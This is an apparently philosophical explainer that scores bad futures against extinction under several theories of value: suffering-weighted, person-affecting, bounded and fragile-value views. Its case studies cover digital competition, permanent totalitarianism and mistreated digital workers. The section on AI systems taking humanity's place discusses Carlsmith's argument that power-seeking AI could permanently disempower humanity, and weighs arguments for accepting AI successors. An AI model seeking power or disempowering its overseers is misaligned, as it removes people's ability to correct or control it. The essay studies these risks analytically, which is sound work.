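Many people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On *prioritarian* views, for example, a given improvement matters more the worse off the person is, so a life with a wellbeing of −100 can subtract much more value than a life with a wellbeing of 100 adds.

Counting each unit of suffering *w* times is a simple way to represent such views, and it sets r = −w in the replacement formula. A future then has the same value as extinction when a share 1/(1 + w) of it is bad, which is 50% if w = 1 and 10% if w = 9.

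If forty systems are in torment, the break-even weight w is 1.5, so most people who give suffering any serious priority will consider that future worse than extinction. If only one system is in torment and 99 flourish, the future is worth 98 at w = 1 and 90 at w = 9. It is worse than extinction only if w is greater than 99.

A high weight on suffering can rest on either of two beliefs. The first is that the worst human pains are further from neutral than the greatest human joys, as they seem to be. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. People can die within minutes, but nothing good that happens to them in a few minutes could raise their chances of leaving descendants by as much as death lowers them, so evolution made pain the stronger signal. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as their pains, and someone who sets w at 9 only because of how human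 brains work would need a different figure for those minds. The second belief is that suffering has a stronger moral claim on us than happiness of equal intensity. New facts about minds wouldn't change a weight based on that belief.

On *lexical* views, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, so a future with any suffering is worse than extinction, even if only one system in a billion contains it. If this applies to all suffering, a single headache would make an otherwise perfect galaxy worse than extinction, so a more plausible version applies only to extreme suffering. On that version, the torment future is worse than extinction but the temple future is not.

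Strict negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering. For them, a hundred excellent systems without suffering are worth 0, the same as painless extinction. The torment lowers that value, but the temples and the forty empty systems don't. Survival could still have positive value on this view if humans relieved suffering that would otherwise continue, such as that of wild animals.

Nearly any realistic future contains some suffering, so people with these stronger views need one of the alternative benchmarks described earlier for Greaves's inequality. They can still rank catastrophes, and would worry far more about a bad replacement than about an inferior one.

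### Person-affecting views and non-identity

On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Painless extinction may be worse for the people alive at the time, but those who would have filled the hundred systems never exist, so they lose nothing. By the same reasoning, leaving forty systems empty is not worse for any future person.

The systems in torment do have victims, but it is hard to say whom the catastrophe made worse off. As in Greaves's road-crossing case, even a small change eventually alters who is born, and a change of regime would do so much faster. Without the catastrophe, the tormented people would never have existed, and different people would have had excellent lives. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

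The problem is even harder in the case of the temples. If a worshipper's ancestors had used her star system better, she would never have existed. Her life is worth living and she could not have had a better one instead, so a strict person-affecting view implies that the temples harmed no future person.

Defenders of such views usually treat bad lives differently. They say that a life worse than nothing is bad for the person who lives it, or that there is a reason not to create it, but that there is no matching reason to create good lives. Under this *asymmetry*, bad replacement counts as bad, but pure loss and inferior replacement do not. Whether the torment future is worse than extinction then depends on whether good lives can offset bad ones. If they can't, even one system in torment makes the future worse than extinction. If good lives can offset bad ones but add no value beyond that,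 the sixty excellent systems offset the forty in torment, and the future is no worse than extinction.

Many people can't accept that the temples are no loss. They might say that if *somebody* is going to live in a system, it is better if that person has a better life, whoever they are. On this view, the temples are a serious loss, but empty systems are still no loss because nobody lives there. This reverses the ranking we get by adding up value, in which emptying a system is always worse than filling it with lesser goods.

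The view also creates a logical difficulty. If the future with empty systems were exactly as good as both the one with excellent systems and the one with temples, then the excellent and temple futures would have to be equally good. To avoid this, defenders can say that some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, or they can let the ranking of two futures depend on which other options are available. Both replies require giving up a single scale with extinction at zero. The calculations in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* leave out views that can't compare every pair of prospects, so the results can't be assumed to apply to those views.

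The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people who already exist when the change begins. If they could have lived for thousands of years, and the temple builders deprive them of the chance of an excellent life, they have a complaint on any person-affecting view. But these people would be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives in the forty systems.

### Views with an upper limit on goodness

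*Beyond Existential Risk* compares a guarantee of Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, with a gamble that gives a 0.1% chance of an even better future and otherwise leads to painless extinction. Intuitively, the gamble is not better, however good that future would be. If this intuition is right, no possible future is more than a thousand times as good as Common-sense utopia. On the total view, however, the same kind of life around a million stars would be a million times as good.

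One way to respect this intuition is to put an upper limit on value. In *bounded total utilitarianism*, we add up everyone's well-being and then apply a function that always rises but never passes some maximum. The limit also prevents fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs any ordinary benefit.

Suppose the maximum is 100 points and every ten excellent systems close half of the remaining gap. The first ten are worth 50 points and the next ten 25. Fifty are worth about 97 and a hundred about 99.9, so losing half of a hundred excellent systems lowers the total by only 3 points. Replacing them with inferior systems lowers it even less. If a temple system is worth a quarter of an excellent one before we apply the function, a future with temples in forty of the hundred systems is still worth about 99 points. Even with temples in all hundred, it would be worth about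 82, so a takeover that would destroy 75% of the value on the total view would not come close to being an existential catastrophe.

Now suppose that bads have no such limit and that each system in torment subtracts 5 points, the average value of the first ten good systems. If torment fills half of the hundred systems, the goods are still worth about 97, but the bads are worth −250, so the total is about −153. Twenty systems in torment are enough to make the future worse than extinction, compared with just over fifty on the total view.

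This result depends on counting goods and bads separately. Joint counting instead subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the limit to what is left. Sixty excellent systems and forty in torment would then count as twenty excellent ones, worth 75 points, while separate counting gives about −102. Forethought finds separate counting more natural, because joint counting makes the total depend on tiny shifts in the balance. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by other galaxies of flourishing, joint counting implies that adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would raise that universe from as good as extinction to nearly the best possible.

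**Whether badness has a limit.** *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that value has no lower limit to match its upper one. In its example, a decision-maker faces Common-sense Infernotopia, the future of excruciating lives that fills the solar system. A new technology could bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when its chance of failure is below 10%, which the paper describes as fairly plausible. (The paper's wording attaches the 10% to the chance of a painless end, but the argument works only if it is the chance of failure.) An infernotopia could apparently always become twice as bad by growing, whereas a tenfold utopia doesn't seem nearly ten times better.

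Forethought adds that a lower limit on value would have terrible implications in a world already close to that limit. More suffering would barely make the world worse, so it would be right to create any amount of suffering for the sake of a little happiness.

If value has an upper limit but no lower one, extinction could be better than survival. Earth's descendants could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia in one system is already close to the maximum value, the best future is worth little more than that one utopia, while the worst could contain 10²² systems' worth of bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that if the chance of that worst future is even slightly more than one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value and extinction would be an improvement. Nobody could rule out a risk that small. Forethought mentions that human survival might still be better if aliens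 would settle the region in our absence and were more likely than us to create hell there.

Even with a lower limit, such views can give great weight to a small proportion of suffering. Suppose the limits are symmetric, we count goods and bads separately, and one solar system's worth of either takes us more than halfway to its limit. A civilisation spread over all 10²² systems that used one part in 10²² of its resources for bads would create one system's worth of them. Forethought calculates that such a future would achieve less than half of the possible value.

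These results assume that the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the value of our future would add up much as it does on the total view, and the temples would again reduce that value by nearly 30%. The verdict would also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians or distant aliens were, which seems irrelevant to what we should do today.

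A limit on the difference humanity makes avoids this, but has another odd result. It can favour one option over another even when the second is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

### Why a small flaw might cost most of the value

The temples are an obvious waste to anyone who doesn't share the builders' faith, but some losses would be much harder to notice. According to a long-running argument about the far future, value is *fragile*, meaning that a civilisation could share nearly all our values, lack just one, and lose almost everything that makes the future worthwhile.

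The usual examples involve powerful artificial minds that pursue only some human values. If they had no sense of boredom, they might find the best possible experience and replay it until the stars burn out. If they cared about the feelings of love and discovery but not whether the love and discoveries were real, their world would be full of people who wrongly believed they had found partners and made breakthroughs. If they cared about discoveries but not experience, they would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

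The last case is a pure loss for anyone who thinks only conscious beings matter. The other two are worse replacements if variety and contact with reality matter. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, might see no loss in either.

Critics reply that an endlessly repeated joy could still be worth a great deal. The argument is also strongest if a single power pursues its goals relentlessly, since a world of competing groups would probably keep more variety. And if small differences in ideals matter this much, two people whose ideals differ slightly would each find the other's perfect world nearly worthless. Some accept that conclusion, while others take it as a sign that the argument proves too much.

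In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If five factors each score 0.7, their average is 0.7, but their product is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A single low score can remove most of the value even when the other scores are high. Forethought gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to about 0.02.

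If the value of the future is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its expected value is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Similarly, someone who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best one.

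A future could fall far short of its potential in many ways. Future people might ban the most valuable goods, treat digital minds as property, or fill the galaxies with identical lives when diversity matters. They might also be wrong about what well-being is. Suppose they create "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. A hedonist might consider this close to ideal. Someone with an *objective list* theory, on which knowledge, friendship and beauty are also good in themselves, could think that nearly everything had been lost. A world rich in art and friendship might reverse their verdicts, because the hedonist would think its resources could have supported far more bliss. Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option that most reasonable views would consider great.

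The product model is a toy model, and its bleak figures come largely from its assumptions. Its scores are random and average one half, whereas people who care about a factor will try to raise it. The model also treats the factors as independent, although freedom may well promote diversity and happiness. Because no score can be negative, the model can represent pure losses and inferior replacements but not a future worse than extinction.

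### How much better the best goods are

A different argument implies that almost every inferior replacement would be a near-total loss. If the best use of resources is vastly better than ordinary good uses, almost any lesser good has close to zero value by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim the *extremity of the best*, and calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium".

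The paper makes the claim testable, at least in principle. It ranks all the likely uses of resources by efficiency, meaning value per unit of resources. Near-best uses are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient likely use. Ordinary good uses have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim holds if ordinary good uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as near-best ones.

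If valorium is far more valuable than ordinary good uses, and people had expected it in all hundred systems, the loss from the forty temple systems would be almost the full 40 points instead of 30. But the loss still depends on what people expected. If they had expected excellent lives, and those lives were only an ordinary good use, both the lives and the temples would be worth a tiny fraction of the best. The temples could still be worth a quarter as much as the lives, which would keep the loss at 30 points.

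*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that we can infer little about the likely arrangements of matter from the fact that almost all possible ones are worthless. For example, General Motors has no trouble making working cars, even though almost no arrangement of metal is one.

The evidence for a huge gap comes mostly from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports suggest that experiences vary enormously, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand. Forethought also doubts that either writer would have made the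 trade.

On the other side, perceived light, sound and weight increase only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. People's choices also count against the claim. Suppose someone could have either ten years as good as the best moments of their life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they know.

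Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Pleasure might rise slowly within one kind of experience but still differ enormously between kinds, such as eating ice cream and holding a newborn child. People may be unable to imagine the best experience, since human minds did not evolve for well-being. On theories other than hedonism, it is hard to see what would count as evidence. For example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful object is a thousand times better than enjoying an ordinary sunset.

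The paper therefore leaves the question open. Forethought had been more confident five months earlier, when *No Easy Eutopia* called it likely that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest. The two positions are compatible, because the best uses could be far better than the others without being a thousand times better.

### The theories side by side

Someone who is unsure which theory is right can't simply average the scores, because each theory has its own scale. Forethought shows how much this matters by comparing two options. The safe one almost guarantees Common-sense utopia. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

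Suppose we are split equally between three utilitarian theories: one with no limits on value, one with both an upper and a lower limit, and one with only an upper limit. If the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because the worst futures are so bad on the third theory. If we instead match the theories in pairs, using the kinds of choice on which each pair seems to agree, the ambitious option is much better than extinction. Forethought draws no firm conclusion about which method is right.

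The table gives each theory's verdict on its own scale, with painless extinction at 0. The first row uses the original scores, and the others change one assumption at a time. Only the signs of the numbers can be compared across rows, not their sizes.

| Theory | Pure loss: forty systems empty | Inferior replacement: forty systems of temples | Bad replacement: forty systems in torment |
|---|---|---|---|
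| Total view | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Critical level of 30 | 60 | 57 | −14 |
| Suffering counts nine times as much | 60 | 70 | −300 |
| No happiness can outweigh extreme suffering | Better than extinction | Better than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Only suffering counts | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | No loss | No loss, unless it matters that other people could have lived better there | Worse than extinction, unless good lives can cancel bad ones |
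| Upper limit on goods only, counted separately from bads | 98 | 99 | −102 |
| Upper limit, after subtracting bads from goods | 98 | 99 | 75 |
| Extremity of the best, if people expected valorium | 60 | Barely above 60 | 20 if the torment is as extreme as the best joy, higher if it is milder |

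## Applying the procedure to four cases

Each of the four futures below contains a large and lasting civilisation. Unless otherwise noted, each is compared with an expected future of a hundred excellent star systems, worth 100 in total, and with painless extinction, worth 0. The shares and relative values are illustrations, not estimates.

### Competition favours beings that enjoy little or nothing

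In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives two reasons to doubt what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution tends towards better things. First, life's progress on Earth from single cells to animals, language and science may have been luck. We couldn't tell from our own history, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone who wondered about the question would still live on one of the few where it didn't. Second, even if progress up to now was almost inevitable, competition could favour something quite different in future.

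Bostrom had earlier listed competition among digital minds as a cause of whimpers, and two scenarios describe how this could happen. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded people find that they can buy time on specialised mental modules that do their arithmetic, handle their language and eventually run their lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so competition favours standard parts over whole minds. The hobbyists who lose out are uploads who prefer to do their own thinking. The result could be an immensely rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nothing could go well or badly for such machines. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

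In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but do little except repetitive, high-intensity work. Friendship, games, art and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. People have time and money for them today because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Human reproduction is slow, and few people try to have as many descendants as they can. A population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence.

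However, play and consciousness might survive as signals. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, and people may dance, joke and write poetry partly to show how capable they are. Bostrom doubts that this would protect what we value. Many extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to copy themselves. Uploads could also let an auditor inspect their minds directly, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. An extravagant display may also be worthless in itself, as when rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest.

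Bostrom calls the beings who keep consciousness and hobbies *eudaemonic agents*. Suppose they hold on to five of the hundred systems and their competitors take the other ninety-five. Then s is 95%.

| Who fills the ninety-five systems | r | New total | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules that feel nothing | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Workers whose lives are barely worth living | 0.1 | 14.5 | 85.5% |
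| Workers whose lives are slightly worse than nothing | −0.1 | −4.5 | 104.5% |

If each system holds twenty billion workers, and an excellent life has a well-being of 100, the last two rows differ only in whether a worker's well-being is 5 or −5. This small difference in how a working day feels determines whether the future is better or worse than extinction. All three outcomes are existential catastrophes at a 50% threshold, but at 90% the outcome with barely worthwhile lives no longer qualifies.

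On the total view, a larger population could again make up for worse lives: a system with four hundred billion workers at a well-being of 5 would be worth twice as much as an excellent one. With a critical level of 30, each of those workers would count as −25, and the system would be worth about −14 on a scale where the excellent one is worth 1. The result also depends on what makes a life go well. Competition might produce workers who love their work, and a hedonist could then rate their lives as highly as ours, but someone who values love, art and discovery for their own sake would still see a great loss.

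The eudaemonic agents' share can shrink without any loss of value. Bostrom compares their competitors to a fire that consumes resources the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. By that comparison, the loss is enormous even if their numbers never fall. But he also allows that agents who feel nothing could be useful. Suppose robots that own property open up a thousand systems, and the eudaemonic agents end up with 150 of them instead of the hundred they would have reached alone. Their share of the systems falls from 100% to 15%, but the value of the future rises from 100 to 150. The formula uses the share of the *expected good* that disappears, which is zero here.

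If the replacement occurred, it could be very durable, because nobody would have to enforce it. A country could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious, playful minds, but it would then produce less than its rivals and eventually lose out to them. People who saw this coming might even give up their hobbies in advance.

Far-sighted beings might escape by working as hard as their rivals while the competition lasts and enjoying the proceeds afterwards. This works only if their copies and successors still want to enjoy themselves by then. Ensuring that takes effort, which rivals who don't care what their successors value can skip. Bostrom claims only that we don't know whether competition leads to such outcomes by default.

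Someone assessing this future could easily mistake productivity for value. Output, technology and complexity would all keep rising, because the competition that destroys the value also drives them up.

Bostrom thinks that if evolution does lead there by default, only a *singleton* could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, strong enough to change which traits succeed. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces.

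### A permanent totalitarian regime

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about that last possibility in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage he posted on Econlib (2008), an economics website, he warns that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

Past totalitarian regimes didn't last. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's explanation that either foreign armies defeated them, or a leader died or stepped down and the successors relaxed control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. News of life in freer countries encouraged this relaxation. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to hear about. Technology could also postpone the problem of succession and make resistance harder.

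Tim Worstall, commenting on Caplan's ideas at Econlib (2005), gave ancient Egypt as an example of a state that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure to change. Egypt is weak evidence that a regime could last millions of years, because its ruling dynasties replaced one another many times. A biological population might also evolve to resist its rulers better over tens of thousands of generations. Digital subjects would be easier to control. 80,000 Hours suggests that rulers could reset a simulation to a point before they lost control.

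It is hard to predict how bad life would be under a totalitarian regime that never ended. In the twentieth century, totalitarian governments in Russia, Germany, China and other countries killed more than 100 million civilians. According to *The totalitarian threat*, these governments needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used it mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A regime that had finished doing this, or had engineered loyal subjects from the start, might have much less use for terror, so its first fifty years might not show what the next million would be like.

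Suppose the regime rules all hundred systems, so s is 100%. One person in twenty belongs to the elite and has an excellent life, with a well-being of 100. One in twenty is a prisoner, with a well-being of −100. Everyone else has a drab life, with a well-being of 5. The average is 4.5, so r is 0.045 and the future is worth 4.5. This is an inferior replacement that loses 95.5% of the value, so it is an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

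If prisoners make up 15% of the population and the drab majority is correspondingly smaller, the average, and so the value of the whole future, falls to −6. The total crosses zero when a little over 9% of people are prisoners. Two regimes could therefore be equally permanent and equally oppressive to most of their subjects, yet one could have positive value and the other negative value because of how they treat a minority. 80,000 Hours writes that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly even worse.

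A regime can be far worse than extinction only if it spreads. If the regime with more prisoners stayed in one system and the other ninety-nine remained empty, the future would be worth −0.06, only slightly worse than extinction.

The theory of value matters here too. If suffering counts nine times as much as happiness, even the regime with fewer prisoners is worth about −36. If the regime does produce contented servants and has no prisoners, a hedonist might consider the future quite good. Someone who thinks freedom is part of a good life would give it a much lower score.

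The easiest mistake with this case is to treat a very long regime as a permanent one. On Econlib, Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for *a thousand years or more*. 80,000 Hours describes this as a 5% risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism, then says the real risk is much lower because most long-lasting regimes wouldn't be perpetual. The difference matters because a thousand years is a millionth of a billion-year future. If every year would otherwise have had equal value, and the regime made its thousand years as bad as they would have been good, it would reduce the future's total value by two-millionths.

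The regime could still do more damage through what it left behind. Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, distinguishes a regime that closes off almost all of humanity's potential from one that leaves it intact, which would be "a dark age in our story". Suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity dies out when the regime falls, and otherwise things return to normal. The expected loss is then about 40 points, almost all of it pure loss from extinction. The thousand years of oppression are terrible for those who live through them but add almost nothing to that figure.

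### AI systems take humanity's place

Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI depend on the assumption that humans losing control of the future would be a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes this assumption explicit. He asks whether, by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand power, whether they will have strong incentives to do so, and whether safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. He then asks whether some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, and whether this will permanently disempower almost all of humanity. His last premise is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

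Carlsmith gives these six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product is about 5%, but in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The last premise is the only one that depends on how good the resulting future would be. He is most confident about it, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

We can't infer the relative value of what comes next from disempowerment alone. If AIs take all hundred systems, s is 100%, but r could be almost anything.

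| What the successors feel | What they do | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pursue a worthless goal and create nobody who feels | 0 | Pure loss |
| Nothing | Create other beings who lead excellent lives | 1 | No loss |
| Mild contentment | Pursue a worthless goal | 0.1 | Inferior replacement |
| Great happiness | Care about friendship, discovery and one another | 1 or more | No loss, or a gain |
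| Moderate happiness, worth 0.6 | Use workers whose suffering is worth −0.9 | −0.3 | Bad replacement |

The successors' values probably matter more than whether they are sentient. If their goals have nothing to do with welfare, any happiness they produce will be a side effect, and there is unlikely to be much of it. They could also cause suffering without intending to. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively. An indifferent AI might therefore build workers that feel pain if such workers did a better job.

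Uncertainty about sentience doesn't justify treating the successors as worthless. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, and conscious successors would have lives as good as human lives, the expected r is 0.7. It could be higher if their experiences might be richer than ours.

To test Carlsmith's premise, we average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI future is worthless (r = 0), a 25% chance that r is 0.3, a 10% chance that r is 1 and a 5% chance that r is −1. The average r is 0.125, so the expected loss is 87.5%. The premise is then true if the threshold is a 50% loss and narrowly false if it is 90%.

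It might also be false if the human future were unlikely to go well, since an AI future worth 12.5 would be slightly better than a human future forecast to be worth 10. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that a definition based on expected value requires assumptions about how good the future would otherwise have been. He leaves the question open and invites readers to use their own definition.

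**The case for accepting successors.** Supporters of succession argue that it would be arbitrary to value a mind for being made of flesh. If AI systems could love, discover and enjoy things as we do, or more than we do, a future full of them would contain what makes a human future good. They also argue that humans have no special claim to be trusted with settling space, since few humans aim to bring about as much good as possible.

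Supporters also think that critics have the wrong picture of AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes this to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, and more generally to the assumption that AI systems will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align them. The evidence for the stereotype's influence is weak, since it comes partly from a Twitter poll. The post also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants.

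A thought experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on that intuition. Suppose we simulate a planet where intelligent, social creatures evolve, and then consider giving them control of the real world. Nobody deliberately gave them human values, but their values came from the same sort of process as ours. We could test them first and hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others in its position. If we would want aliens to treat us this way, the golden rule gives us a reason to treat the creatures this way too.

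This is probably the best argument that an unaligned AI could be a worthy successor. But predicting what such creatures would do with real power might be as hard as aligning an AI. The argument also barely applies to systems that companies train to do profitable work, which wouldn't share our evolutionary history.

**The case against.** Opponents can grant that biological bodies have no special value and still reject succession. Most parents wouldn't agree to have their children painlessly replaced by kinder, cleverer and happier ones. They would refuse even knowing the new children would be happier, because they love the ones they have. In the same way, people can want humanity to continue without proving that humans are the best use of the universe. On a person-affecting view, AI systems that never exist lose nothing, but people alive today would lose something they care about deeply if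 humanity were replaced.

Handing over the future also risks error. To do it safely, people would need the right account of value and a way to check that their successors were acting on it, and they might get only one attempt.

Some opponents would accept gradual change where each generation endorses the next, but such endorsement is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Thousands of small steps could each seem reasonable to the people who took them and still lead to a world that everyone at the beginning would have rejected. That could happen without any AI takeover.

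Carlsmith partly agrees with both sides. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to power over AI systems, and he says sharing power with them may be the right path, especially if they are conscious and cooperative. His premise concerns *unintentional* disempowerment. He wants people to choose such a path knowingly rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

Much of the disagreement remains even if both sides agree on the successors' welfare. Suppose it would be 10% greater than human welfare. On an impartial measure, r is 1.1 and there is no loss. Someone who thinks half the value of the future lies in its being *human* would give the human future 50 points for welfare and 50 for humanity's continuation. The successors' future would get 55 for welfare and none for continuation, a loss of 45%. A takeover could also be a terrible wrong even if r were 1, because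 it might kill eight billion people. Killing them wouldn't become permissible just because their deaths hardly affect a sum that covers a hundred star systems.

An assessor who imagines successors with strange aims is likely to score them at zero without asking what their lives would be like or what else they would create. The opposite mistake is to assume that intelligence brings good values. Carlsmith points out that an AI whose goal is to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent. He considers cooperation a more complicated reason for optimism, since intelligent agents may have practical reasons to treat others well. But relying on those reasons seems unwise to him if the AI systems are much more powerful than humans.

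### A prosperous society rests on a wrong it does not recognise

Preventing an AI takeover could lead to a different bad future. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. Carlsmith thinks that careless efforts to contain, train and use such systems could seriously harm them, and that we have very little idea how to tell which ones deserve what kind of concern. A society might therefore keep control of its AI systems, become rich from their work and never realise that they were suffering.

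Farmed animals could be in the same position if settlers took today's farming methods to other planets. The evidence that animals suffer is much stronger than the evidence that machines do. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council that argued for treating at least all vertebrates as capable of pain.

The philosopher Evan Williams discusses the general danger in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). One reason to take it seriously is that many people who kept slaves, or lived comfortably among those who did, thought of themselves as decent. Another is that a society can go wrong in many ways. If it faces ten independent questions about who matters and how to treat them, and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all ten right is about 35%.

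Now suppose each of the hundred systems has ten billion citizens, each with a well-being of 100, and ten digital workers for every citizen, each with a well-being of −15. The workers' suffering is mild compared with the torment in earlier examples. Each system's citizens are worth 1 and its workers −1.5, so each system is worth −0.5 and the whole future is worth −50.

The citizens have excellent lives, could have abundant freedom, art and friendship, and would call their society the best in history. With ten workers per citizen, total well-being falls below zero if each worker's well-being is below −10. With a thousand, anything below −0.1 is enough. A future can therefore be worse than extinction even if no one in it is in agony, as long as the minds that suffer vastly outnumber those that flourish.

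It takes some care to choose the comparison, because the citizens owe part of their prosperity to the workers. Suppose that without them the citizens' well-being would have been 80, so that the future would have been worth 80. The workers then bring the total down by 130 points. With whole systems as the units, s is 100% and r is −50 ÷ 80, or −0.625, which gives a loss of 162.5%. Decent treatment might have been better still. If the citizens had accepted a well-being of 90 so that the workers could have lives at 5, each system would have been worth 1.4 and the future 140. (If the workers ran on machines in places that would have stayed empty, and made no difference to the citizens, their suffering would be an addition and not a replacement.)

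The citizens may reach a very different answer from their own evidence. If they reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the workers can suffer, they should expect the workers to reduce the total by 15 points, from 100 to 85. Someone who knows that the workers suffer would put the total at −50. As with Greaves's secretly permanent dictatorship, each answer is correct given the evidence behind it. The citizens don't need to be sure before they act. Even a 10% chance gives them a strong reason to find out more, and if the chance is above two-thirds, the expected value of their whole civilisation is negative.

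Theories of value differ even more on this case than on the others. If only beings who can reason and take part in society matter, and the workers don't qualify, the future is worth the full 100. If suffering counts nine times as much as happiness, it is worth −1,250. Designers could try to avoid the problem by creating workers who enjoy serving. That would satisfy a hedonist, but not someone who objects to making people who can want nothing else.

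Surveying this society's members about how they live would be a very poor way to judge it, because the survey would reach all the citizens and none of the workers. A constitution that guaranteed every citizen a vote wouldn't help either, because the workers aren't citizens.

How long the wrong lasts depends on whether people can still discover it and are able to stop. A breakthrough in the science of consciousness might persuade the citizens within a generation that the workers are conscious. If the citizens then freed them, a century of suffering would be a tiny part of a billion-year future. The wrong could last far longer if the citizens' incomes depended on not asking whether the workers are conscious, or if designers built the workers to be unable to complain. And if the founders had already assigned an AGI to enforce a constitution in which only citizens have rights, the discovery might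 come too late to change anything.

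## Weighing it against extinction

Measures that protect humanity from extinction can also make its future worse. A world government might stop terrorists from releasing an engineered plague and then keep its emergency powers permanently. To judge such a government, we have to compare the risk it removes with the harm it does over all the time that follows.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had argued earlier that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being and are neutral about risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* is mainly an argument against Maxipok.

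Maxipok doesn't rank preventing extinction above preventing replacement, since a replacement that destroys most of the future's value is also an existential catastrophe. But it doesn't distinguish between better and worse OK futures, or between better and worse catastrophes. A future with forty systems of temples and one with a hundred excellent systems both count as OK, so Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the second, though it is worth 30 points more. Painless extinction and sixty systems in torment both count as failures, though the second is 20 points worse.

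These omissions would hardly matter if nearly all likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that this is true, and less useful if the value of futures varies continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption that futures divide this way *Dichotomy*. Under Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is very likely to fall in either a low cluster or a high one, and no action people could take would move it outside these clusters.

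For example, suppose every likely future is worth either less than 1 or more than 99 out of 100. Improving a future within its cluster can gain at most 1 point, while moving it from the low cluster to the high one gains at least 98. As long as people can noticeably change the probability of catastrophe, they would lose very little by focusing only on that.

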